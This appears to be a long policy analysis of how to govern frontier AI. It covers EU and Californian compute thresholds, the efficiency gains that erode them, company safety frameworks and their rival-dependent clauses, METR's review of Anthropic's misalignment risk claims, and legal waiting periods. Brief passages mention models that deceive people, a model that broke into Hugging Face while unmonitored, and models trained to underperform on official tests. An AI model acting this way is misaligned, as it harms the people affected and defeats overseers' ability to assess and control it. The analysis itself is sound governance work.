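| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 147.1 (144.7–153.7) | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | Speculative |
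| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 (147.3–156.3) | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Speculative |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 27 January 2026 | 148.4 (145.5–154.7) | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Likely |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 24 April 2026 | 149.7 (146.9–156.9) | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | Likely |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 after 173 days, using about an eleventh of the compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 0.3 points after 260 days, using about a seventh. If the estimates are right, the EU presumes that GPT-5 poses a systemic risk but doesn't presume this of the other two models, which are about as capable. Both are open-weight models, so neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek can withdraw its model after an accident.

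GPT-5 is much more clearly above the threshold than Kimi K2.5 is below it. GPT-5 would fall below the threshold only if Epoch's estimate were more than 6.6 times the true figure. That is possible, since the estimate is speculative, but it would be a large error. Kimi K2.5 would cross the threshold if its true figure were 1.7 times the estimate.

Epoch's estimate puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro 3% below the threshold, which is too close for anyone outside the company to say with confidence which side it is on. The answer may depend on what counts as training. The EU's total includes fine-tuning and the computing used to generate artificial training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at about 1% of pretraining compute in most cases and 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model.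 If Epoch's estimate covers only pretraining, adding 1% would leave DeepSeek-V4-Pro under the threshold, but adding 14% would put it over.

Kimi K2.5 is therefore the better example of a model that falls outside the presumption. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, also shows the weakness. It scored 146.6, half a point below Grok 4's score five months earlier, and Epoch estimates that it used less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute.

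GPT-5 was probably below the American threshold of 10^26. SB 53 may still cover OpenAI, because outside estimates put the training compute of its earlier GPT-4.5 well above that. But duties that apply to each large model, such as the report at release, would not apply to a model like GPT-5, even though it was the best in the world when it came out.

### How long a fixed threshold lasts

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a compute threshold becomes less effective over time. Better chips give a developer more operations for its money, and better training methods give it more ability for each operation. These improvements have two effects. The *access effect* is that a given ability becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more ability, so the biggest spenders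 move further ahead. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had already described the same two effects for models that need less data.

Suppose some dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, requires a certain level of performance. At first nobody can reach that level. As efficiency improves, the biggest spender reaches it first, then a medium-sized company can afford to, and eventually an individual can. By then, the biggest spender has gained other abilities that nobody else has.

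The time a fixed threshold lasts follows from the access effect. Let C be the compute that an ability takes when it first appears, T the threshold, and g the factor by which the compute needed for that ability falls each year. After t years the ability takes C/g^t. It drops below the threshold when C/g^t = T, so

t = ln(C/T) / ln(g)

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. Results from Mertens and colleagues support a figure within that range. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold in at most 26 months, or at least sixfold a year. Comparing GPT-5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives a fall of about 15-fold a year, though this also reflects differences between the two companies' methods. The table applies these rates to the EU threshold.

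| Yearly fall in compute needed | An ability that first took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-5) | An ability that first took 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4's estimated compute) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 21 months | 43 months |
| 6-fold | 13 months | 26 months |
| 15-fold | 8 months | 17 months |
| 60-fold | 6 months | 11 months |

These times are how long it would take before a developer with up-to-date methods could reach the ability without crossing the threshold. Some developers would cross it anyway, because they use more compute than they need or want a stronger model.

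Cutting the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would add 25 months of coverage at the slowest rate but less than seven months at the fastest. To keep covering the same ability, the Commission would have to divide the threshold by g every year. If g is 60, the threshold would fall to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP after one year. That is close to the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission's guidelines begin to treat a model as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The strict rules would then apply to nearly every general-purpose model.

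The political pressure has mostly been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted this to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). There is a reasonable case for it, because as developers use more compute, the threshold catches more models that are far behind the frontier. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, used an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP but scored 6.5 points lower than Kimi K2.5. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A fixed threshold therefore covers too many weak models and too few strong ones.

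The threshold is slow to change. The Act requires the Commission to update it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief EU countries on an update, but the threshold is still 10^25 in the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026. Moonshot and DeepSeek both came close to GPT-5 in less time than that.

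### The warning period

A computing-power threshold can be useful even if followers' training runs fall below it, because of the performance effect. If the biggest spenders usually reach new abilities first, a regulator that watches only their training runs will usually see new dangers when they first appear. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to reckless or malicious people the "critical period". It is about as long as the followers' lag, which in 2026 has been four to six months for general ability and six to seven months for hacking.

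A regulator can gain time by learning of a model before its release. The EU's notification rule helps because the two-week deadline can start as soon as a developer knows that a run will cross the threshold. But the notice shows only that a large model is coming, so the regulator still has to find out what the model can do. Suppose tests reveal a dangerous ability one month before the leader's release, and a follower publishes the weights of an equally capable model six months after that release. The government then has seven months to prepare. If the tests take place two months after the leader's release instead, it has four months.

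While a developer is ahead, software companies can use its model to find and fix software flaws, as Anthropic's partners did with Claude Mythos Preview. Some of that time must go to installing updates, because the fixes have to reach users before attackers can exploit them. An open-weight model has already produced working attacks from Firefox fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users.

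Pilz and colleagues list other measures governments could take: requiring leading companies to share what they know about dangerous abilities, paying them to build defences, and controlling the physical materials an attacker would need. In biology, such controls mean screening orders for artificial DNA and restricting some laboratory equipment. A government can do this within months if it already has the legal power and staff. Passing a new law and building a screening system would probably take longer than the lead lasts, so preparation has to begin before anyone finds the danger.

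Extra time helps defenders more in some fields than in others. They can repair a software flaw before attackers find it, but Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable biological AI model may not find a cure for a biological agent that a weaker model helped to design. Where attack is much easier than defence, they think governments may need to prevent the ability to carry out such attacks from spreading, which no compute threshold does by itself.

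If the leader discovers a danger and then pauses, the warning period is no shorter, because followers still take as long as before to reach the same ability. But when they reach it, the leader's best model will be less far ahead of theirs than without the pause, and defences built with it will be weaker. Pilz and colleagues similarly say that putting safety ahead of new abilities could narrow the gap.

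The argument depends on the biggest training runs producing new abilities first, which is only roughly true. Grok 4 scored lower than GPT-5, even though Epoch estimates that it used about 7.6 times as much compute. A regulator should therefore watch all the largest runs, not just the single biggest. Specialised models can be dangerous even when trained with very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, needed only about 10^20 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold, and similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon.

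### Reasoning at run time and distillation

Training compute also doesn't account for what happens after training. A model that works on a problem for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, can do things it could not do in a single quick answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that none imposes a duty based on computing used at run time. It adds that even the most detailed defence of the EU's approach treats enforcement at run time as unsolved.

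This gap matters more for attackers than for ordinary users. An attacker with a model below the threshold can pay for more run-time computing on one valuable target. The Firefox attacks cost roughly $1,000 each, which is far too little for anyone monitoring large data centres to notice.

Heim and Koessler wanted thresholds to count only pretraining compute. They reasoned that later improvements were worth at most a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and that a smaller model could not use them to leap past several generations of larger ones. That was sensible in mid-2024, before the first reasoning models came out. Since then, reinforcement learning and run-time computing have become more important relative to pretraining, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes. The EU's wider count now looks like the better choice, although it still leaves out run-time computing.

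The EU's rules partly cover distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Under the guidelines, a distilled model's total includes the compute used for the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge. A company therefore cannot avoid the threshold by distilling its own large model into a smaller one. But a company that secretly copies a rival's closed model doesn't know how much compute the rival used, and it has a strong reason not to report the copying.

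Fine-tuning an open-weight model is even easier to miss. It usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. This exemption spares thousands of harmless projects from paperwork, but it also lets someone train the safeguards out of a model without taking on those duties.

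Sara Hooker, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism is fair if regulators use a threshold to decide which models are safe, but weaker if they use it only to choose which models to examine first, which is the use that Heim and Koessler defend.

### Thresholds that move with the frontier

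Heim and Koessler describe a threshold that would move automatically, such as a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model. If Grok 4 had been the largest model, the threshold would have been 5 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5 would have been above it, but Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used only between a ninth and a fifth of that amount.

A threshold that rises as training runs grow suits early warning, because it keeps a regulator's attention on a few companies. To keep covering an ability already known to be dangerous, a threshold would have to fall as methods improve. A single threshold cannot do both, so a government that wants early warning and lasting coverage needs a rising threshold for notification and some other test for models with known dangerous abilities.

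### Capability tests

The obvious alternative is to classify models by what they can do. The AI Act already takes this approach in part, since it defines systemic risk by "high impact capabilities" and uses compute only to presume that a model has them. A rule covering any model that scored at least 148 on the ECI would have included GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, regardless of how much compute they used.

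A legal threshold at 148 would cause disputes, because the June intervals for all three models extend below it. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the official test. For safety, tests of specific abilities, such as the simulated network attacks that the UK AI Security Institute uses, would be better than a general index. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute, capability and risk thresholds have separate functions and cannot replace one another. It makes sense to use compute first to decide which models to test early, then use the test results to decide what safeguards they need.

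The EU unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when its powers were about to begin, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If tens of models cross the threshold within a few months, a team of that size cannot study each one closely before followers catch up. It would do better to examine the few that are clearly beyond anything already available.

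### Rules for companies

Laws can also apply to a company as a whole rather than to individual models. Such laws would cover a model like GPT-5, which may use less compute than its predecessor, as well as models that a company uses only internally. SB 53 partly takes this approach by adding a revenue test for its heavier duties.

Revenue and spending are easy to check, but they are poor guides to danger when a follower can match an older frontier model cheaply. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI by time, as any AI no more than 12 months behind the best. This rule adjusts automatically as methods improve. It would cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which reached GPT-5's level after eight and a half months, and Kimi K2.5, which was even closer.

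The rule's weakness is that someone has to measure the lag. GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind the frontier on one index and 3.4 months behind on another. Under a 12-month limit, both figures would have led to the same decision, so the rule can tolerate a good deal of error for the closest followers. The rule would be much harder to apply to a company about a year behind, and it would stop covering a model after a year even if the model was still dangerous.

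### Monitoring chips

Governments could also monitor computing hardware. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check who their large customers are, look for suspicious activity and prepare to shut down models that are causing harm. These checks could reveal a large training run that a developer failed to report.

Oversight based on computing power works only while dangerous training needs many chips. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 4,000 A100 chips three months. If the compute needed for the same ability falls sixfold a year, about 110 chips will be enough after two years. If it falls 60-fold a year, the top of the range, about one chip will be enough. *The Closing Window* concludes that oversight through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

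Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Once someone publishes the weights of such a model, anyone with a good home computer can run it where cloud companies can't see it.

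## Do companies' safety commitments hold when rivals are close?

Companies' written promises to hold back have weakened since 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each kept the option to proceed when a careless rival has an equally dangerous model. In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI halted some training in 2026, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November when its policy did not clearly require it to. When rivals are close, companies are more likely to keep promises that shorten their lead by only a few days, such as giving outside evaluators access.

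### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for when it can train or release stronger models. The developer names a dangerous level of ability, tests whether a model has reached it, and promises to hold such a model back until specified safeguards are in place.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It sets two levels of danger, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model rated High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development. An internal group recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations.

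Astra was the first model to reach the upper level. OpenAI delayed its release because of early tests, which it reported on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating, which means that with the right tools Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added safeguards and released the model within days. The framework therefore delayed a valuable product, but by weeks rather than months.

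A safeguard that depends on a test doesn't help if the developer misjudges the model, and one failed this way in July. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face that month because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

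Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework just as a model was reaching the framework's highest level. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities or said how sure it must be that its safeguards work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team, which does this work, in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

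### What the earlier versions promised

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, promising not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It repeated this promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards for the next level of ability were not ready in time. But the promise was never quite unconditional. A footnote in the 2024 version let Anthropic consider weakening its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

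OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, was also stricter on paper than its successor. It had four risk levels and allowed release only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, and further development only if that risk was high or lower.

Some early promises were hard to keep for ordinary reasons. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year of its safety policy, including a round of tests that finished three days late. Anthropic then lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because its testers had been rushing to meet the shorter one. None of the lapses was serious, but the change shows that thorough testing is slow compared with the seven weeks that a leading model typically keeps its lead.

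Anthropic substantially rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It argues that if careful developers paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but acknowledges that this had not yet happened. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

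Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. The objection has force, because if a company withdraws a promise before keeping it requires a sacrifice, outsiders have little reason to trust the next one. Anthropic's argument against stopping alone, like others of its kind, is much weaker against a delay of a few weeks than against an indefinite stop, so the company could have kept a smaller promise, such as a minimum delay regardless of what rivals do.

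### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, saying that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, admit publicly that it is making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

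The last condition limits how far safeguards can fall. Suppose two companies have safeguards worth 100, and a third releases a dangerous model with safeguards worth 60. The first two may drop to just above 60, but no further. This floor holds only if companies judge one another's safeguards correctly. If two companies each believe the other's safeguards are 10% weaker than they are, and each drops to just above that level, both fall from 100 to about 90, then 81, then 73. Announcing a reduction publicly helps because the rival can correct a mistaken estimate of its safeguards.

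Google DeepMind gives more weight to what rivals' models already make possible. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows it to consider other public models when deciding whether a release is acceptable. The company reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. It may also accept its security for a model's weights if that security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. The passage does not require Google to announce that it has relied on a rival's weak protections. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* likewise finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

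Google's reasoning makes sense when the rival is far behind. In early autumn, open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability. After a lag of that length, a criminal can download a model that hacks as well as Google's older one, so blocking that ability in the older model prevents little harm. By then the leading companies have stronger models, which still need their safeguards. The reasoning is more dangerous when companies are nearly level, because each can cite the other's model as the reason its own release adds little risk.

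Anthropic's 2026 policy makes delay depend on being in the lead. The table summarises version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. The first three rows are Anthropic's own scenarios, and the last is the case those scenarios leave out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no rival soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
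| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those rivals' safeguards, and delay until it can |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A rival is close, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No promised delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

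The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress has doubled, automated research is a plausible cause, and further acceleration looks likely.

Anthropic may be near that bar, because METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The policy is stricter, though, since it compares the current pace with the fastest Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Even if Anthropic had crossed the bar in November, the first promise would hardly have applied, because OpenAI was level with Anthropic on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

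If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models already pose similar risks, its own rules require approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about those rivals and what it has done to press for regulation. This makes the decision more visible, but Anthropic can still go ahead.

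### Two developers a few weeks apart

Suppose developers A and B both promise to hold back if they have clear evidence of being in the lead. A is three weeks ahead. Each knows its own progress but has to guess the other's, and the error in its estimate of the gap has a standard deviation of eight weeks. Eight weeks is modest, since companies have kept finished models private for months.

If "clear evidence" means being 95% sure, and errors in the estimate are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 weeks, a developer needs an estimated lead of at least 1.645 × 8, or about 13 weeks, before its promise applies.

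| A's true lead | Chance that A has clear evidence of it |
|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 10% |
| 13 weeks | 49% |
| 26 weeks | 95% |

When the true lead is three weeks, B also has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that it is clearly ahead. If the two errors are independent, there is about an 88% chance that neither company holds back. The promise works well when the lead is six months, but no company has recently been that far ahead of its nearest rival.

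With a weaker standard of evidence, companies would hold back much more often. If each did so whenever it thought it was more likely than not to be ahead, A would hold back 65% of the time and B 35%. Both would proceed in only 23% of cases. But A's delay would be short, because its promise ends when its lead does, after about three weeks.

A promise to hold back only while others do has a different weakness, which is that it never requires anyone to go first. If companies A and B are both being careful, the promise requires each to stay careful. But if neither is, both could keep the promise faithfully for years without having to start.

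Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' safeguards applies only if all of them show that their safeguards are strong, which is less likely when there are more rivals. If each of three rivals has an independent 80% chance of showing this, the chance that all three do is 51%. With five rivals, it is 33%. The promise covers any company that will "soon" have a highly capable model, and by one index the best open-weight model was only three months behind in early December. If three months counts as "soon", a single Chinese developer with weak safeguards could release Anthropic from its promise to match the others.

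Still, a conditional promise can give other companies more reason to improve their safeguards than an unconditional one. A company can gain by racing past a rival that will stop no matter what. But if the rival has promised to match good safeguards, a company that improves its own and can prove it gets better safeguards from the rival in return. Anthropic makes this argument itself, writing that such commitments may help if other developers also invest in showing outsiders that they are careful.

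On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that each company demonstrate safeguards before every step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help identify the steps, and it decided to publish how its own scores have changed (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). If rivals published comparable scores, each would have a better idea of who was ahead. But the proposal does not set the first limit or the test for passing it, so companies do not yet have a rule to follow.

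### The Race to the Top

Amodei has a more hopeful account of competition, which he calls the Race to the Top. One company shows that a careful practice is possible, and others adopt it because they compete for the same employees and customers. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few of these messages, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

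This mechanism can also work from second place, though less strongly, because it does not depend on anyone knowing who is ahead or waiting for a rival to act first.

Mowshowitz doubts part of this account because people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, which may lead rivals to overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. He also considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so in his view rivals that copied them would still not be safe.

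Safety frameworks are the best evidence that a practice can spread between developers. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted it that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with a framework. When Anthropic published its framework, OpenAI's GPT-4 was first on the index, and Anthropic had never been first. The practice therefore spread from a company that was behind, which is consistent with Amodei's account.

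Hiring was probably not the main cause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish such frameworks. California now requires one from large developers. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices meet the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). Nobody has separated the effect of competition for staff from that of government pressure.

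The number of frameworks is also a poor measure of how strict they are. Escape clauses have become common too, and they may spread through imitation just as good practices may. Anthropic had one in a footnote in 2024, OpenAI wrote a more prominent one in 2025, and Google's 2026 text lets it weigh its rivals' safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared, but Anthropic still made its own promises more conditional ten months later.

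Embedded evaluators are a more recent example. Anthropic committed to them in the autumn without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei notes that the White House accord then advocated similar steps across the industry. It is too early to tell how much access other companies will give evaluators.

### Commitments that cost little time

Anthropic's 14-day rule, announced in November, requires a wait before a new model may help to build stronger ones. It costs much less than two weeks of progress, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If research goes r times as fast with the new model as with the old one, then

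days of progress lost = 14 × (r − 1)

measured at the old pace. A new model that makes research 10% faster costs Anthropic 1.4 days, and one that makes it 25% faster costs 3.5 days, about 7% of a seven-week lead. With six such models a year, the second figure adds up to 21 days. This fits the AI Futures Project's expectation that the rule, if Anthropic keeps to it, will slow progress more than the six-week delay in pretraining.

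The two-week rule would set a developer back further if models became much more useful for research. If a new model doubled the pace of research, the delay would be the full 14 days. Developers would therefore be most tempted to drop the rule when a new model could do most to shape its successors. Two weeks is also short for a thorough check. Under its own policy, Anthropic gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a risk report.

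Embedded evaluators shorten a company's lead even less, since training can continue while they work. The company risks embarrassment and the loss of secrets, but it can reduce both risks by limiting what the evaluators publish.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, applies the same approach to several rivals at once. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Because all the main American developers have to meet the same requirements, none loses much ground to another. Chinese developers gain slightly, but an audit that runs alongside training should do very little to shorten a lead of several months.

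The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline faces no legal penalty. The deadline for hiring auditors to check internal controls also falls a month before the minimum standards for those controls are due, on 31 January 2027. Early audits may therefore measure each company against its own rules, which would make the audits easiest to pass for the companies with the loosest rules.

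### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic replaced part of its old promise to pause with a promise to explain its reasoning. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, which assesses how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. About once a year, an independent company checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether Anthropic's conclusions are right.

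METR examined one of those conclusions in October 2026, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

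METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would have been too reassured, which is a strong argument for letting outsiders see the full text. Anthropic's policy guarantees an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

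Anthropic let a critical outsider see unflattering evidence and publish a verdict on it, and in that respect the review reflects well on the company. The review also shows limits to what the published assessments can support. Anthropic's policy allows an early case for safety to rest mostly on what models cannot do, but that argument weakens with each stronger model, including those Anthropic has not released. Anthropic has promised that if it crosses its "highly capable" threshold with a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Based on METR's evidence, it could not yet make that argument without relying on the limits of its models.

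## Does a national lead leave room to slow every company?

The US lead over China is long enough for a law that makes every American developer wait two or three months before using a new model in AI research. It is too short to allow the "extra year or two" that Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put the lead at about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The writer Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

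A company that pauses alone uses up its lead over its nearest rival, often only a few weeks. If a law delays all American developers equally, their order stays roughly the same, and the United States uses up its lead over China instead.

The order might still change if the law were badly worded. Anthropic's own 14-day rule covers only models that advance the frontier. Suppose a law had the same limit but a 60-day wait. Developer A finishes a model that advances the frontier on day 0 and can't use it for research until day 60. Developer B finishes an equally good model on day 35. B's model doesn't advance the frontier, so B can use it at once and has better research tools than A for 25 days. To avoid this, the law would have to cover every model above a fixed level of ability, including those that only match the leader's.

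### The proposals and their critics

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers included senior executives. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) counts 1,224 signatures and points out that the letter asks for a way to slow down later, without calling for a slowdown now.

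Amodei went further in the September essay, proposing that companies admit embedded evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. In 2023, Amodei had thought a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can act as agents, deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers with more time would now have something to study.

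In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei suggested in November a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly better model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Parekh says Amodei had considered two other ways to slow frontier AI development. One would cap the computing power that companies use for research on new capabilities. The other, which Amodei now prefers, would block models that reach a dangerous level of ability until their safeguards catch up.

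These methods would use up the national lead at different rates. Under Cotra's formula from earlier, a cap that halved the computing power for experiments would cut the pace of research to about 71% of what it was. The US would then lose about three and a half months of its lead each year, so a six-month lead would last about 20 months. If the cap also halved the work done by AI systems that do research, which run on chips too, the lead would last only a year. The effect of a block on dangerous models is much harder to predict, because the block lasts until the safeguards are ready. That might take a week, or it might take longer than the whole lead.

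Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that was winning.

In September, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Each company can slow down by itself, but it may fall behind its rivals if it does. Agreeing with rivals to slow down together is harder, and Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

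Sacks then called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The charge is partly fair, because a rule that preserves the order of American developers benefits the current leaders. But the wait would burden companies with the best models most, and a small company that never trained a frontier model would not have to wait at all.

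Other critics disagree about the plan. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that it slows AI too much, while Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that it slows AI too little. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Even if each 14-day wait delayed Anthropic by the full 14 days, six of them would add up to only 84 days.

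### How much of the lead would a legal wait use?

The simplest calculation assumes that all progress stops during each wait and that China doesn't slow down. A six-month lead would then cover two 90-day waits or three 60-day waits, and a 12-month lead would cover four or six.

This overstates the cost because, as under Anthropic's 14-day rule, research continues with the previous model. If research goes r times as fast with the new model, then, measured at the new pace,

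delay per wait = length of wait × (1 − 1/r)

A 60-day wait therefore sets research back by 30 days if the new model would have doubled its pace, and by 12 days if the model would have made it a quarter faster. The table shows how many waits would use up the US lead. The lower number in each range is for 90-day waits and the higher is for 60-day waits.

| US lead | All progress stops | New model would double the pace | New model would add 25% |
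|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 3–4 | 7–10 |
| 6 months | 2–3 | 4–6 | 10–15 |
| 12 months | 4–6 | 8–12 | 20–30 |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Making researchers wait 60 days before using each new model would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The 60-day wait causes a total delay of only about twice its length because the model researchers can still use is only slightly behind the new one.

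Lifland's group gets similar results, but this is weak confirmation because the group uses the same model. It estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians, and the ranges around them are very wide.

If China didn't slow at all, a 126-day delay would leave the US about eight months of a 12-month lead and less than two months of a six-month lead. It would slightly exceed a four-month lead.

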